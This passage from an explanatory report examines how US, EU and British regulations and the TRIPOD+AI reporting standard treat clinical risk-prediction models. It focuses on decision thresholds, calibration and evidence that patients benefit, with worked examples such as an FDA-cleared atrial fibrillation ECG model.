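Once every practice has the model, a service can estimate the programme's effect by comparing people just above the threshold with people just below it. People with risks of 9.9% and 10.1% are almost identical, but only the second group is offered the programme. If the programme cuts onset by 22% and everyone offered it joins, about 8% of those just above the threshold would develop the disease, compared with 10% of those just below. The result applies only to people near the threshold, and the service needs many of them to measure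 such a small difference.

### Rules in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, but the law exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions for exemption:

- The software does not analyse medical images or signals, such as an ECG trace.
- It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, age or a single laboratory result.
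- It supports a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it.
- The professional can review the basis for a recommendation and need not rely mainly on the software.

The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules for some software that would qualify for exemption except that it offers only one recommendation. One of the agency's examples is software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood marker. The agency would still oversee the same software if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. It would also oversee software that gives its recommendations to patients instead of professionals.

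A boosted model that estimates five-year diabetes risk from health records could plausibly avoid device regulation on these terms if its developer explained it well enough. The FDA recommends a plain-language account of the method, the data and the validation results, and a notice when a patient's inputs are missing. The agency also describes mammography software trained on 100,000 cases that would still count as a device, partly because doctors could not tell which variables had influenced its recommendations. Doctors could have the same difficulty with a model that uses 300 inputs, like the one in Ontario.

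The guidance is not binding, and it contains no recommendation that developers justify a decision threshold, demonstrate calibration or show that patients benefit. A clinician could receive a full description of a class-weighted model with a high AUC and still not learn that its probabilities are far too high.

Models that read ECGs do not qualify for the exemption, and the FDA reviews them as devices. According to *Tempus ECG-AF*, by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, the FDA cleared one in June 2024 that predicts atrial fibrillation within 12 months. The clearance was based on a retrospective study that measured the sensitivity and specificity of the algorithm alone and did not examine how clinicians performed with its help.

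In a retrospective test of this model on 4,017 people aged 65 or over, 240 developed atrial fibrillation within a year. The model flagged 391 people, 74 of whom developed the condition, giving a PPV of 19%. Before the test, the researchers had set minimum values of 20% for sensitivity and 85% for specificity. Setting these targets in advance didn't ensure that they were clinically worthwhile, since a model that only just met both would have had a PPV of 8% in these patients, barely above the 6% of all patients who developed the condition.

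Other American guidance is unsettled. The FDA withdrew its document on the clinical evaluation of medical software in January 2026, according to the law firm Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). The agency's draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life dates from January 2025, and it plans to finalise this in the 2027 fiscal year, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026). Van Amsterdam and colleagues criticise the FDA's existing principles for AI devices because they focus monitoring on predictive performance, which can improve while patients are harmed.

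### Rules in the European Union and Britain

The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, and usually requires an outside body to assess it before sale. The manufacturer must present clinical evidence that the benefits outweigh the risks, and must keep collecting data once the software is on sale. This comes closer to requiring evidence of benefit than the American exemption does. But the regulation does not require a randomised trial for such software, or specifically require calibration or a threshold based on harm and benefit.

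The AI Act adds requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Developers must test them against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance, state their accuracy in the instructions and provide for human oversight. Setting thresholds in advance is useful, but the Act does not require them to reflect the consequences of false positives and missed cases, and its high-risk requirements do not mention calibration.

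These requirements are not yet in force. After an amendment in 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). By October 2026, only one of the technical standards that developers can use to show compliance had appeared. Wery (2026), in *IA : que prévoit l’accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle ?*, explains that the amendment also aims to remove double regulation, which could affect how much the Act adds to the rules for medical devices.

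In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 apply to software with a medical purpose. They too require manufacturers to show that the risks are acceptable when weighed against the benefits to patients, but they don't prescribe a decision threshold or a calibration test. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stricter duties to monitor devices in use and report serious incidents.

The strongest British requirements for a threshold come from clinical guidelines, such as NICE's 10% threshold for statins, rather than from the device rules. A developer offering a boosted model in place of QRISK3, the calculator NICE recommends, could meet the device rules without evidence that 10% is the right threshold for the new model's probabilities.

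### What TRIPOD+AI requires authors to report

TRIPOD+AI, the reporting standard for prediction research, is more specific than any of these laws. Its 27-item checklist covers a model's intended use, the definition of the outcome, the treatment of missing data and the source of the participants. Under the checklist, researchers who corrected for class imbalance should state why and how they did so, and whether they recalibrated the model afterwards. Researchers whose model sorts people into groups should explain how and why they chose the thresholds.

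Under the checklist, authors should also justify their choice of performance measures (such as discrimination, calibration and clinical utility) and report the results with confidence intervals, including for important subgroups. If a paper follows the checklist, a reader could spot many of the problems in a class-weighted model with a 50% cutoff.

TRIPOD+AI governs what authors disclose, so a paper can comply fully even if its model is poor. An author who writes that the threshold maximised the Youden index has reported how it was chosen, even if that threshold yields 24 false positives for each true positive at the margin. TRIPOD+AI applies only to studies that develop or evaluate a prediction model. Researchers who run a randomised trial of a model in use follow a separate standard, CONSORT-AI, which covers how clinicians used the output and what happened to the patients.
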